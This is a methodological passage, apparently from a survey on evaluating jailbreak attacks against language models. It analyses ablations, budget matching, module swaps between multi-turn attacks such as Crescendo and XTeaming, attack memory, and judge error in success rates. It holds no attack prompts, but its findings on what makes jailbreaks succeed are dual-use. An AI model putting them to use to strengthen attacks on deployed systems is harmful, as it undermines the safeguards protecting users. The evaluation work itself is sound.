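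The remedy is to replace a loop's decisions but keep its attempts. The outer-loop ablation draws five settings at random from the same pool and runs the usual inner search in each. In the inner-loop ablation, the same helper model writes five different requests for each setting from the same instructions, but never sees an answer or a verdict. Both ablations keep the cap of 25 calls, the judge and the stopping rule. Making both replacements at once gives the varied-request control used in the three-step split of an attack's gain. Sending one fixed request five times is a poor substitute for the inner loop because it removes variation as well as feedback.

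Researchers in other fields already run ablations this way. *Evaluator-in-the-Loop Monte Carlo Tree Search via LLM Agents for Motif Scaffolding* (2026), a paper on protein design, compares four versions of a search, each with a budget of 100 evaluated candidates. Choosing design steps at random scored 0, generating candidates independently and filtering them scored 6, a greedy search guided by the evaluator scored 48, and the full tree search scored 89. Because the budgets were equal, the 41-point gain over greedy search can be attributed to the tree.

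A component may also use calls to gather information. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that improves harmless prompts within 250 calls. The program first uses 16 calls to measure how noisy the task is, then uses the result to decide how many examples to test each candidate on. In the ablation, Liu and colleagues still made the 16 calls but ignored the measurement, and the average score fell from 71.6% to 69.8%. The 1.8-point drop therefore measures the value of using the information. Giving the 16 calls back to the search would instead have tested whether the information is more useful than 16 more calls of search.

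Ablated versions should log attacker calls and tokens too, because replacing a component can change how much work the attacker does. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) makes the same point about programs that search for better code.

### Two loops need four runs

The value of one loop can depend on whether the other is present, even when the budget is fixed. These invented success rates are all for attacks with the same budget B.

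| | Inner loop without feedback | Adaptive inner loop |
|---|---|---|
| Random outer loop | 50% | 58% |
| Adaptive outer loop | 62% | 85% |

Adding the adaptive inner loop to the plain attack gains 8 points (50% to 58%). Adding it when the adaptive outer loop is already there gains 23 (62% to 85%). The outer loop is likewise worth 12 points or 27. Neither loop has a single true value, because 15 of the points appear only when both loops are adaptive:

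85 − 62 − 58 + 50 = 15.

A usual ablation removes one loop at a time from the full attack. Here it would attribute 23 points to the inner loop and 27 to the outer loop. These add up to 50, although the full attack beats the plain one by only 35, because the 15 shared points are counted twice. Adding one loop at a time to the plain attack gives 8 and 12 points, which leaves out the shared points. Averaging each loop's gain over the two orders gives 15.5 points for the inner loop and 19.5 for the outer loop, which add up to 35. This average over all orders is called the Shapley value.

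A full factorial design runs every combination of components. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a review of methods for explaining a model's predictions, notes that removing one component, or adding one alone, bases the estimate of its effect on a single comparison. *HyperSHAP* (2025) instead considers every subset of a program's settings when explaining their effects. Testing every combination of two loops takes only four runs, but the number doubles with each additional component.

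In *More Is Not Always Better*, Ming Liu (2026; not the Liu of the prompt optimiser) ran all 32 combinations of five components of a language-model agent. With a small Llama model on 100 mathematics questions, the agent with all five scored 24%, and the agent without its planning component scored 42%. In a usual ablation, planning would therefore appear to lower the score by 18 points. Averaged over all orders of adding the components, it lowered the score by 5.7 points. On another benchmark, a model that added up the components' separate effects explained 92% of the variation, so interactions are not always large, but finding out whether they are requires the extra runs.

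An interaction is harder to measure than a difference between two rates, because the errors in all four rates contribute to it. With four separate samples of 200 requests, the 15-point interaction in the invented example has a 95% interval of about 2 to 28 points. With samples of 50, the interval includes zero. Running all four versions on the same requests usually narrows the interval.

An attacker deciding whether to add an inner loop to an attack that already has an adaptive outer loop should look at the 23 points, not the 15.5-point average. The average is more useful for describing where the attack's success comes from. The simplest way to report both is to print the four rates so that readers can calculate the differences.

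### A nested search on video models

In *Scene Jail*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked models that accept video and text together. The outer loop of their attack chooses a video setting and the inner loop chooses the accompanying text, with K = 5 and M = 5. They ran ablations on three open models at temperature 0, using 750 requests from the public HADES collection. They also varied K and M separately, without a budget-matched control. They published the rates for those two runs only by model, so the means for those runs in the table are simple averages of the published rates.

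| Version | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-32B | InternVL3.5-38B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack, K=5, M=5 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| Random settings, K=5, M=5 | 56.8% | 64.7% | 86.3% | 69.2% |
| One fixed text, K=5 | 70.5% | 64.9% | 80.5% | 72.0% |
| Full attack, K=5, M=1 | 73.7% | 73.6% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| Full attack, K=1, M=5 | 85.9% | 78.3% | 70.5% | 78.2% |

The outer-loop ablation follows the remedy closely. It draws five random settings and runs the same inner search in each, so the cap stays at 25. The success rate drops by 25 points on average, by 38 on Qwen2.5-VL and by only 7 on InternVL. With 750 requests, sampling error is a few points at most, so how the attack chooses its settings clearly matters, at least on the two Qwen models.

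However, feedback from the target may explain little of this 25-point difference. The attack ranks settings mainly by a helper model's score for how well each one fits the request, and the helper assigns this score without seeing the target's answers. Past successes and failures only break ties. Most of the difference could therefore come from choosing a suitable setting in advance, which counts as variation rather than feedback.

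The random version loses the attack's memory as well as its choice of setting. The full attack remembers which texts have succeeded in each setting and reuses them on later requests, but a freshly generated random setting starts with an empty memory. A fairer replacement would pick at random from the existing pool and keep the memories. The random version may also make fewer calls to the target under equal caps. If the attack fails three times to produce a usable video for a setting, it moves on without contacting the target, and the setting still counts towards K. The random version may lose more calls this way because it needs a new video for every setting, while the full attack can reuse videos that have already passed the checks.

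Chen and colleagues also tested the request on a plain background with no video setting, which averaged 39.5%. They credit the random settings with the 30-point rise to 69.2%, but they state K = 5 only for the versions with video settings. If the plain version had only five tries on its single background, the comparison mixes the effect of the settings with that of up to 20 more calls.

### The missing control for the inner loop

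The published ablation of the inner loop replaces the adaptive texts with one fixed text, and the average success rate falls from 94.3% to 72.0%. At temperature 0, the fixed version makes about five distinct attempts per request, one in each setting, while the full attack makes up to 25.

The run with K = 5 and M = 1 uses adaptive texts but makes only one try per setting, and it averages 72.1%. With five tries each, adaptive and fixed texts perform almost equally. Nearly all of the 22-point gain in the published ablation appears only when the inner loop gets its extra tries.

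The averages hide differences between the models. With one try per setting, the adaptive text scores 3 points higher than the fixed one on Qwen2.5-VL and 9 points higher on Qwen3-VL, but 12 points lower on InternVL. The attack's helper may write texts that suit some models better than others, and a single fixed text may happen to suit InternVL.

Raising M from 1 to 2 lifts the average success rate from 72.1% to 82.6%. If the second try in each setting were an independent repeat of the first, the average could reach as much as 1−(1−0.721)², or 92%. Repetition with varied texts could therefore easily account for the whole rise, though the memory may still have helped.

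The run with M = 1 isn't a perfectly clean comparison either. Under the published rule, the last inner try must use a new text if the attack hasn't yet written one for that setting. With M = 1, the only try is also the last, so the attack never resends a text from memory, though it can still show earlier successes to the helper as examples. Raising M from 1 to 2 therefore allows direct reuse and adds a try at the same time, and the published runs cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

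The ablations do not include a version with five varied texts per setting, written without feedback. This version would keep the attack's own choice of settings and the cap of 25. If it scored close to 94%, the inner loop's gain would come from variety and extra tries. If it scored close to 72%, most of the gain would come from the memory.

This control would be unusually easy to run here. When the helper writes a new text, its input includes the setting and up to three texts that succeeded there on earlier requests, but not the target's refusals. Clearing the stored texts before each request would therefore leave five new texts per setting, written without feedback. Chen and colleagues clear the stored texts between runs but not between requests.

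### Splitting a fixed budget between the loops

A researcher can also keep the total number of calls fixed by lengthening one loop while shortening the other. This shows how best to divide the calls between the loops, though it doesn't measure what either loop contributes. The published runs allow three such comparisons, again averaged over the three models.

| Cap on target calls | Fewer settings, five tries in each | Five settings, fewer tries in each |
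|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.2% (K=1, M=5) | 72.1% (K=5, M=1) |
| 10 | 89.1% (K=2, M=5) | 82.6% (K=5, M=2) |
| 15 | 91.9% (K=3, M=5) | 87.9% (K=5, M=3) |

At all three caps, staying in one setting works better than spreading the calls over five. With five calls, the advantage is 12 points on Qwen2.5-VL but under 2 on InternVL, which is within sampling error. One likely reason is that the attack tries the best-fitting setting first, so each additional setting is probably a worse match. Another is that M = 1 prevents direct reuse of stored texts. The result therefore applies to this attack's way of ordering settings, and a different outer loop might do better with more settings.

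Chen and colleagues ran the rival attacks in their original configurations, without a search comparable to the new attack's. The strongest rival on these three models, MCV, averages 72.8%. The new attack does no better than that with one try in each of five settings, so its lead on these models depends on how it uses the additional calls.

Studies of nested searches outside security suggest that no single split of the budget between starts and revisions is best. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three methods in which a language model improves computer programs, varying the number of independent starts and revisions per start across a full grid. The best split changed with the method, the task and the total budget. On one task, the method that ranked worst with one start ranked best with forty. A researcher who tests only K = 5 and M = 5 could therefore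 rank two attacks wrongly even if their budgets are equal.

More inner search can even reduce performance. *EvoDuet* (2026) describes a system whose inner loop searches the web before its outer loop edits a solution. On a denoising task, one round of searching per edit scored 58%, three rounds scored 82% and five scored 34%. According to the paper, five rounds left too little of each step for editing. In an attack that stops at its first success, adding a call at the end cannot lower the success rate, but under a fixed cap on calls, an extra call can lower it if it replaces a more useful one.

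Candidates that need repeated testing create a further trade-off. In the prompt optimiser by Liu and colleagues, each round tests k new candidates on s examples each. With B calls in total and 16 for the initial measurement, the number of rounds is

(B − 16 − s) / (k × s), rounded down.

With B = 250 and k = 2, testing on 10 examples leaves 11 rounds, and testing on 25 leaves 4. An attack faces the same trade-off when the target runs above temperature 0. It can send 25 different requests once each, or send five requests five times each, which tests fewer requests but shows more reliably which of them is best.

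### Two calls per success, and the failures left out

Chen and colleagues report that the two variants of their attack, which differ in how the video displays the request, average 2.51 and 2.09 target calls per successful request across eight models. They take these low averages as a sign that the attack seldom uses its whole budget, but the averages, like those published for PAIR, exclude failed requests.

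The correction again counts every failure as using the full budget, here 25 calls. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, the first variant succeeds on 82% of requests with an average of 2.76 calls. The corrected average is 0.82 × 2.76 + 0.18 × 25, or about 6.8 calls, and failures account for two thirds of them. Across the eight models, the corrected averages are 4.4 and 4.5 calls for the two variants. The second variant no longer appears to use fewer calls, because it fails slightly more often. The corrected averages are upper bounds, since a setting without a usable video takes up one of the five outer trials but makes no target calls.

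The averages are also hard to reconcile with the runs at smaller K. On InternVL, 70.5% of requests succeed with one setting, 84.5% with two, 89.6% with three and 93.7% with five. If these were stages of the same run, a success in the second setting would need at least six calls, one in the third at least eleven, and a later one at least sixteen. The average over successes would then be at least 2.95 calls, but the paper reports 2.65. The full attack may have skipped some settings that had no usable video, or its fuller memory may have let it succeed in the first setting more often than the run with K = 1 did. In the second case, the runs at different K also differ in memory.

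Averaging attempts over successes alone can also reverse a comparison between ablated versions, as in *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's attack on language models keeps a memory of rewriting methods that have worked before. On the requests where it succeeded, the attack needed an average of 25.4 attempts without any memory and 26.0 with a memory from which it drew at random, so random memory looks slightly worse than none. But the attack succeeded on 118 of 150 requests with random memory and on only 108 without memory. When each failure counts as 80 attempts, the maximum allowed, the averages are 37.5 with random memory and 40.7 without.

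Zhang and colleagues also report averages over requests on which both attacks succeeded. This makes the comparison fairer because both averages cover the same requests, but it leaves out requests on which only one attack succeeded. On the Qwen3.5 model, their attack used 20% fewer attempts than AutoDAN-Turbo when averaged over each attack's own successes, 20% fewer over shared successes, and 39% fewer over all requests. The first two figures describe speed, and the third also reflects their attack's higher success rate.

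### Gains that disappear by the end of the budget

The fixed-text ablation can overstate a loop's benefit because it also reduces the number of attempts. An ablation with equal caps can understate the benefit if researchers look only at the final success rate. Zhang and colleagues tested their full attack and four ablated versions on 150 requests, with at most 80 attempts per request, and also reported the success rate at smaller budgets.

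| Version | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 33.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| No new methods added to memory | 10.0% | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| No removal of weak methods | – | 38.7% | 82.0% |
| Random choice from memory | – | 25.3% | 78.7% |
| No memory | – | 20.7% | 72.0% |

When the attack can't add new methods, it scores 40 points lower at 20 attempts, but only 7 points lower at 40 and 80 attempts. Adding methods therefore makes the attack much faster, which the results at 80 attempts alone would not show.

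The version that draws from memory at random is the most useful of the four, because it changes only how the attack chooses from its memory. It trails the full attack by 65 points at 20 attempts and by 15 at 80. The full attack succeeded on 24 requests where this version failed, and the reverse happened on only 2, so the attack's way of choosing from its memory seems to help. However, an attempt is not always a target call here, because a filter drops some candidates before they reach the target, and the number dropped may differ between versions.

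Plain repetition also cannot explain the full attack's success rate, which rises from 33% at ten attempts to 90% at twenty. If attempts 11 to 20 were an independent repeat of the first ten, the rate could reach at most 56%, so later attempts must be stronger than earlier ones on the same request. Part of that strength may come from the revision process rather than the memory, since the success rate of the version that cannot add methods also rises far above its ceiling under independent repetition, which is 19%.

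*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a similarly small final gap in a search for computer programs. Its control draws programs at random from the same space as the guided search. The best random program was 76.6% accurate, only 5 points behind the best guided one, but the median accuracy was 17.5% for random programs and 65.6% for guided ones. For attacks, the success curve over all budgets can show a difference like this one, which the final gap does not reveal.

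### Memory carried from one request to the next

Both of these attacks learn from earlier requests, so in effect they have a third loop over the whole test set. This complicates any budget stated per request.

Before the test began, Zhang and colleagues filled their attack's memory in a warm-up that took 1,145 attempts on separate requests. In a longer run, the attack then made 987 attempts on its first 50 test requests. Including the warm-up, it averaged 43 attempts per request, slightly more than the 41 for the version without memory. The average dropped to 30 after 100 requests and to 17 after 400. Whether the memory saves attempts therefore depends on how many requests the attacker has. An attacker with a single request gains nothing from the warm-up unless someone else has already done it.

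Warm-up can be a much larger share of the total when the test itself uses few calls. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that learn which of 70 known attacks to use on a given model. It treated this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one option and sees only that option's result. The programs made one pick for each of 9,036 training requests, then faced 1,239 test requests. With one pick per test request, two of the learning methods beat a uniformly random choice by 37 and 27 points, averaged over 15 open models.

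Random choice is the right kind of control, and both sides had the same number of picks during the test. But training adds 7.3 calls per test request, so a control with the same total would get about eight random picks per request instead of one. Shukla and colleagues tested up to five picks and report that learning still did better, but the learning methods still had the additional training in those tests. If the attacker later uses the learned choices on a million requests, the number of training calls per request becomes negligible, and one random pick is again the fair comparison.

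The memory can also change during the test. Shukla and colleagues compared programs that stopped learning after the warm-up with programs that kept learning from test requests. Continued learning raised the success rate by 6 points for one method and 5 for another. Removing the warm-up markedly lowered the success rate of methods that receive only the result of their own pick. These programs therefore seem to learn mostly during the warm-up.

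When an attack learns during the test, the order of the requests can affect the result. Chen and colleagues ran their attack on HADES in five random orders, starting each time with an empty memory. The success rate varied by at most 0.7 points on each of the three models, which is good evidence that the reported success rate was not due to a lucky order. The memory may still matter, since the attack could learn equally useful things in every order.

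Testing random orders also reveals little about the worst case. Shukla and colleagues looked for an order that would mislead a simple learner, which tries all 70 attacks on the first 129 training requests and then uses only the best one. On Llama-3.1-70B, they found an order that led the learner to choose an attack with a success rate of 5.1% on the test requests. A bandit method trained on the same order reached 67.2%. Such an order would rarely occur by chance, but requests sorted by topic could have a milder version of the same effect.

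The number of attempts can fall during a run even if the attack isn't learning. In the long run by Zhang and colleagues, the average fell from 19.7 attempts in the first 50 requests to 10.9 in the last 50. The memory is a plausible cause, but later requests might also have been easier. If the test set contained near-duplicates, the attack could save attempts by repeating an earlier success, which would be little evidence of improvement on new kinds of requests. Running the version without memory on the same 400 requests in the same order would show how much of the decline comes from the requests themselves.

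Three runs on the same requests can separate the effect of a memory's warm-up from the effect of learning during the test. The first run clears the memory before every request, the second freezes it after the warm-up, and the third lets it keep growing throughout the test. The difference between the first and second runs measures the effect of the warm-up, and the difference between the second and third measures the effect of learning during the test. All three runs need the same cap per request, and the warm-up calls should be reported separately.

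Experiments should repeat any run whose memory grows, with the requests in a different order each time. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) does this for methods that choose the order in which to try a fixed set of attacks. It uses the same set of request orders for every learning method and lets the result on one request influence only later requests. Each complete pass through the requests then counts as one observation.

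Each ablated version also has to build its own memory. If a researcher removes the inner loop's feedback but starts the test with a memory that the full attack has filled, the ablated version can reuse texts that only the full attack could have found, and the inner loop will look less valuable than it is. Researchers can prevent this by starting every version with an empty memory and giving each the same warm-up requests and the same number of warm-up calls.

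## Experiments that swap components between attacks

A swap experiment compares different attacks' versions of the same component, whereas an ablation compares a component with nothing or with a random stand-in. People who design attacks more often have to choose between their own version of a component and a rival's. To test that choice, the researcher writes several attacks in one framework, as sets of modules with matching inputs and outputs, then exchanges one module while keeping the other modules, the requests, the helper model, the limits and the judge fixed. Every version is a complete attack, so the swap doesn't remove a loop, but a new module can still change how many tries the attack makes.

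### Search algorithms for fooling text classifiers

An early example comes from attacks on text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as positive and negative film reviews. These attacks replace words with near-synonyms until the classifier gives the wrong label. *TextAttack* (2020), a software framework for such attacks, builds each one from four parts: a goal that defines success, constraints on the edited text, a transformation that proposes edits, and a search method that chooses among those edits by querying the classifier.

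In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) noticed that researchers proposing new search methods often changed the transformation or the constraints as well. A higher success rate could then come from a better search or from a larger set of permitted edits. To separate the two, they ran the same search methods within each of three fixed search spaces, which differ mainly in their source of substitute words. The table shows part of the results for 500 film reviews and a classifier based on the BERT language model, with no limit on queries.

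| Search method | Word vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, words in random order | 17.6% | 48.8% | 53.4% |
| One pass, most important words first | 17.0% | 53.6% | 54.0% |
| Greedy (keeps the best edit at each step) | 20.6% | 78.6% | 59.4% |
| Beam search (keeps the best eight texts) | 21.8% | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Particle swarm (60 texts that exchange edits) | 21.8% | 82.4% | 65.4% |

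The weakest method in the HowNet space succeeded more than twice as often as the strongest one in the word-vector space. A researcher who introduced the random-order method together with HowNet would seem to have beaten particle swarm with word vectors by 27 points, even though random order is 34 points worse when both methods use HowNet. A good search method also helps more in the HowNet space, where the best and worst methods differ by 34 points, than in the word-vector space, where they differ by 5.

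Yoo and colleagues also compared success under query limits. On the two review datasets, the one-pass methods led at small limits, but greedy and beam search overtook them at larger ones. Ranking the words by importance usually takes one query per word before the attack changes anything, so random order led at the smallest limits but fell behind at all larger ones. Particle swarm succeeded about 1% more often than beam search on average, but needed roughly six times as many queries.

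A year later, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, showed why the methods had scored so similarly in the word-vector space. Under its constraints, the average word has 0.72 permitted substitutes, so there is hardly anything to search. They tested a method that keeps trying random substitutes and retains any that bring the classifier closer to a mistake. It succeeded on 17.3% of the film reviews, within the range of the more elaborate methods. With all constraints removed, it reached 98.7% using 16 queries on average, while greedy search reached 100% using 1,112 queries. Success rates could not separate good searches from bad ones in either test, because the first was too restrictive and the second was too easy.

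This random method uses the classifier's probabilities to decide what to keep, so it can't serve as a control without feedback. Attacks on classifiers often get such a graded signal from every query, whereas a chatbot's refusal may give a search very little information. So although the same experimental design can be used for language models, the size of the gains doesn't carry over to them.

### Five conversations in one framework

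*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang whose attack keeps a memory of rewriting methods) applies the design to five attacks that spread each attempt over a conversation: Crescendo, Chain of Attack (CoA), Foot-In-The-Door (FITD), ActorBreaker and XTeaming. It divides each attack into five modules. The attack strategy sets a plan for the conversation, prompt generation writes the next message, and the evaluation function scores the target's answer. Prompt refinement revises a message that has failed, and flow control determines whether to go on, retry, restart or stop.

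All five attacks used the same helper model, Qwen2.5-32B, on 159 HarmBench requests. Before swapping any modules, Zhang and colleagues measured how much each attack's success depended on its limits and its judge. The original setting followed each attack's own paper, with up to 50 interactions per request. The limited setting allowed up to ten interactions per request, with three retries per turn and no restarts. Both settings capped conversations at five turns.

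On GPT-5, CoA's success rate fell from 81.1% in the original setting to 45.9% in the limited one, XTeaming's from 56.6% to 31.8%, and ActorBreaker's from 35.2% to 15.1%. FITD's fell by only 6 percentage points, and Crescendo's rose slightly, from 24.1% to 24.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that some success rates partly measure how much search an attack was allowed.

The losses are no larger than repetition would predict. Fifty interactions allow five runs of ten. On GPT-4o, ActorBreaker succeeded on 30.8% of requests in the limited setting, so five independent runs could reach at most 1−(1−0.308)^5, or 84%. Its original setting reached 64.8%. None of the 20 combinations of attack and target exceeds the maximum calculated this way, so the additional interactions may have helped these attacks only by giving them more tries.

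Zhang and colleagues take Crescendo's steady results as a sign of efficient search. That reading is fair at ten interactions, but the comparison at 50 is unfair to Crescendo. Crescendo retries a turn only after a flat refusal and never restarts, so a conversation without refusals ends after five interactions under either cap. With the larger budget, ActorBreaker and XTeaming could start again with a new plan and CoA could keep retrying or backtracking, while Crescendo could only retry refused messages more often. The limited setting also changes several limits at once, including the number of plans an attack may draw up, so the comparison can't show which limit mattered. The same problem arises when Nguyen and colleagues cut the rewriting attack from 25 responses to five.

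An interaction can take more than one target call. After each turn, CoA's flow control requests a second response from the target to compare with the first. Ten interactions, as He and colleagues count them, could therefore take CoA up to 20 target calls.

### The same answers under three judges

CoA and FITD each use their own yes-or-no judge, and the other three attacks share a judge that scores answers from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues also rescored the answers, counting a success only if all three judges agreed. With two scoring methods and two budget settings, each attack has four success rates on GPT-4o.

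| Attack | Original limits, own judge | Ten interactions, own judge | Original limits, three judges | Ten interactions, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

The attacks originally rank in the order CoA, XTeaming, FITD, Crescendo, ActorBreaker. With both the budget and judge controls, the order becomes Crescendo, XTeaming, CoA, ActorBreaker, FITD. FITD's drop comes entirely from the judge control, since it scores 17.6% at either budget when all three judges must agree. The budget control lowers ActorBreaker's score more than the judge control does, and the two lower XTeaming's score by about the same amount.

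The change in which attack ranks first is less certain than the drops lower in the ranking. Under three judges, XTeaming is 8 points ahead of Crescendo with the original limits and 7.5 points behind with ten interactions. With 159 requests, both gaps are within sampling error if the two rates are treated as independent. On GPT-5, XTeaming leads after both controls, with 25.2% against 18.3% for Crescendo, which ranked last of the five attacks in the original setting.

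Requiring the judges to agree also favours some attacks. A combined verdict is at least as strict as each judge's own, and the five-point judge was already the strictest of the three, so the success rates of attacks that used it from the start had less room to fall. CoA and FITD also stopped searching once their own lenient judges accepted an answer, which may have left useful interactions unused. Their corrected rates measure how often the attacks as published meet a stricter standard. Measuring how well their searches could do under that standard would require using the strict judge to guide the search too.

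The three judges also all use one model, GPT-4o, with different instructions. They may share its mistakes, so their agreement doesn't replace checking them against human judgments. On FITD's answers, however, CoA's judge reported less than half the success rate that FITD's own judge did, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that judges written for one attack may overfit to it.

### One path through the modules

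Zhang and colleagues started from Crescendo, with GPT-4o as the only target and up to 20 interactions per request. They tried the other attacks' prompt generation in place of Crescendo's and kept whichever version scored best, then did the same for prompt refinement and then for flow control. Replacing Crescendo's prompt generation lowered the success rate substantially, while changing refinement or flow control made less difference. They conclude that prompt generation accounts for most of the variation in performance and that the other two modules provide moderate gains.

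Five versions of each of three modules make 125 possible attacks, and this path tests at most 13 of them. Like an ablation that changes one part at a time, it can miss interactions between modules, and the order of the changes can affect the result.

Here the order of the swaps probably makes refinement look less useful than it is. Zhang and colleagues compared refinement modules while Crescendo's flow control was still in place, and it triggers a revision only after a flat refusal. XTeaming's flow control triggers one whenever an answer fails to beat the best score so far. A refinement module that rarely runs can't make much difference, however good it is, and some of the gain from changing the flow control afterwards may come from refinement running more often.

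The comparison also favored Crescendo because its generation module ran with the refinement and flow control designed for it, while each rival's ran with components designed for a different attack. Crescendo's three modules were left unchanged, but others had to be modified to work together. CoA, FITD, ActorBreaker and XTeaming each had to generate from a single plan, FITD lost one of its two refinement procedures, and CoA's flow control could no longer backtrack.

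"Prompt generation" also covers more than wording. In the swaps, each attack's strategy moved with its generation module, so the result reflects both. More importantly for judging search, Crescendo and XTeaming write each message after reading the conversation so far, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Crescendo and XTeaming did better. If so, much of the gain attributed to generation comes from feedback, and the result does not show that reading the target's answers matters little. Running Crescendo's generation with the target's answers withheld would separate the effect of feedback from that of the rest of generation.

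Zhang and colleagues also tested the strategy module in another way. They combined Crescendo's and XTeaming's generation with the same refinement and flow control, then ran each complete attack up to 15 times, each time only on the requests where it had not yet succeeded. XTeaming used a different plan for each run. Crescendo used the same plan for every run, with a helper model at temperature 1.2 to vary the messages. Crescendo's success rate rose faster, but both attacks ended at about the same level. Repeating one plan with random variation therefore worked about as well as using a new plan each time.

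### How faithful is a rewritten attack?

Every swap experiment depends on rewriting other people's attacks, and small details of the rewriting can affect the results as much as the choice of module. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rewrite 30 published attacks for one framework, then compared their success rates with those in the original papers under matched settings. The differences averaged only 0.26 points because those in opposite directions cancelled out. Individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above, and the average absolute difference was 5.7 points.

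The average difference is small partly because of the repair procedure. Attacks that came out more than 10 points too low got another round of repairs, but attacks that came out too high did not. The repairs raised six attacks by an average of 8.6 points, so without them the average difference would have been about −1.5 points.

Fang and colleagues also rewrote five of the attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with access to the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, and for one attack the difference was 49 percentage points. They attribute the gap mostly to low-level choices that the papers leave out, such as default settings and output formats. A researcher who swaps in a module written from a paper's description could easily mistake the effect of such an omission for a weakness of the module.

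In the same project, Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models and grouped them by type of search. On GPT-4, attacks that revise requests using the target's answers averaged 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that sample many candidates. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with the first group averaging 26.8% and the second 50.9%. These averages don't isolate the effect of search, because the attacks also differ in budget and much else. But they make it risky to assume that a ranking of modules on GPT-4o holds on other models.

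### A recombined attack on 21 models

Zhang and colleagues tested their analysis by using its results to build a new attack, CrescendoX, which combines Crescendo's generation with XTeaming's refinement and flow control. They ran all three attacks on 21 models with the five-point judge and the same limits of five turns and 20 interactions, without restarts. CrescendoX beat both source attacks on 19 models. On 14 of these it led the better source by more than 12 points, which is beyond sampling error, but it led by only 0.6 points on Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 on GPT-4o. Crescendo was ahead by 6 points on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3 on Claude Haiku 4.5, both within sampling error.

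This supports the analysis, because a choice made on one model produced a stronger attack on many others. It doesn't establish how much each module contributes. The published rates still allow two partial comparisons, because CrescendoX differs from XTeaming only in generation, and from Crescendo only in refinement and flow control.

| Change | Average gain, 21 models | Gain on GPT-4o | Gain on GPT-5 |
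|---|---|---|---|
| XTeaming's generation replaced by Crescendo's | 20.4 points | 2.5 points | 6.0 points |
| Crescendo's refinement and flow control replaced by XTeaming's | 15.6 points | 5.7 points | 13.6 points |

Generation gains slightly more on average, but the other two modules gain more on 8 of the 21 models, including GPT-4o, the model on which generation had seemed to dominate. The large drops on GPT-4o presumably came from the attacks that plan their messages in advance rather than from XTeaming.

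Part of the 15.6 points may also be due to additional tries. Both attacks are capped at 20 interactions, but XTeaming's flow control retries more readily than Crescendo's, so CrescendoX probably uses more of them, while Crescendo can stop after five. The comparison gives only success rates, not the number of interactions used. If Crescendo had used its leftover interactions for a second, independent run, its success rate could have reached at most 1−(1−s)², where s is its rate for one run. CrescendoX scores below that ceiling on 15 of the 21 models. On Qwen 3.5 Flash, however, Crescendo scored 28% and CrescendoX 65%. Even three independent runs of Crescendo could not have exceeded 63%, so something other than repetition must have helped on that model.

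A more conclusive experiment could use only Crescendo's and XTeaming's versions of the three modules, which would give eight attacks instead of all 125 combinations. Three of the eight already have results on all 21 models, and running the other five would show whether refinement and flow control depend on each other. Each attack should restart until it has used its full allowance of target calls, so that a module that stops early doesn't look worse merely because it made fewer attempts. Testing a few random recombinations would also help. If most of them also beat their source attacks, CrescendoX's success would be weak evidence that the analysis had found the right modules.

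## Audits of judges and re-tests of successful prompts

When Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as successful only if three judges agreed, one attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. The drop shows that the judges disagree, but human labels are needed to show which verdicts are wrong. Several research groups have audited judges against such labels. Others have re-tested prompts that succeeded once to find out how much of the success was luck.

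### How a judge's mistakes enter a success rate

Suppose an attack makes one try per request and truly succeeds on a share α of them. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful answers that it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed answers that it accepts by mistake. On average, the measured success rate is

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

An attack's measured success rate includes both the real successes that the judge detects and the judge's false alarms. It ranges from the judge's false positive rate (FPR), for an attack that never works, to its true positive rate (TPR), for one that always works. If the same error rates apply to an attack and its control, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, a true search gain of 20 points would appear as 12.

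The error rates often differ, however. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally vulnerable, with α = 0.5, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. One system scores 0.60 and the other 0.46. These are the error rates that produce those scores:

| System | TPR | FPR | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |
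| Second | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 |

The judge is equally accurate on both systems, but it is lenient with the first system's answers and strict with the second's, which creates a false difference of 14 points. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a similar problem in practice. Two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer but rarely made this error on other models. Judge errors can also differ between attacks on the same model, since some attacks produce more garbled or invented text, which is more likely to cause false alarms.

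### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for α gives

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

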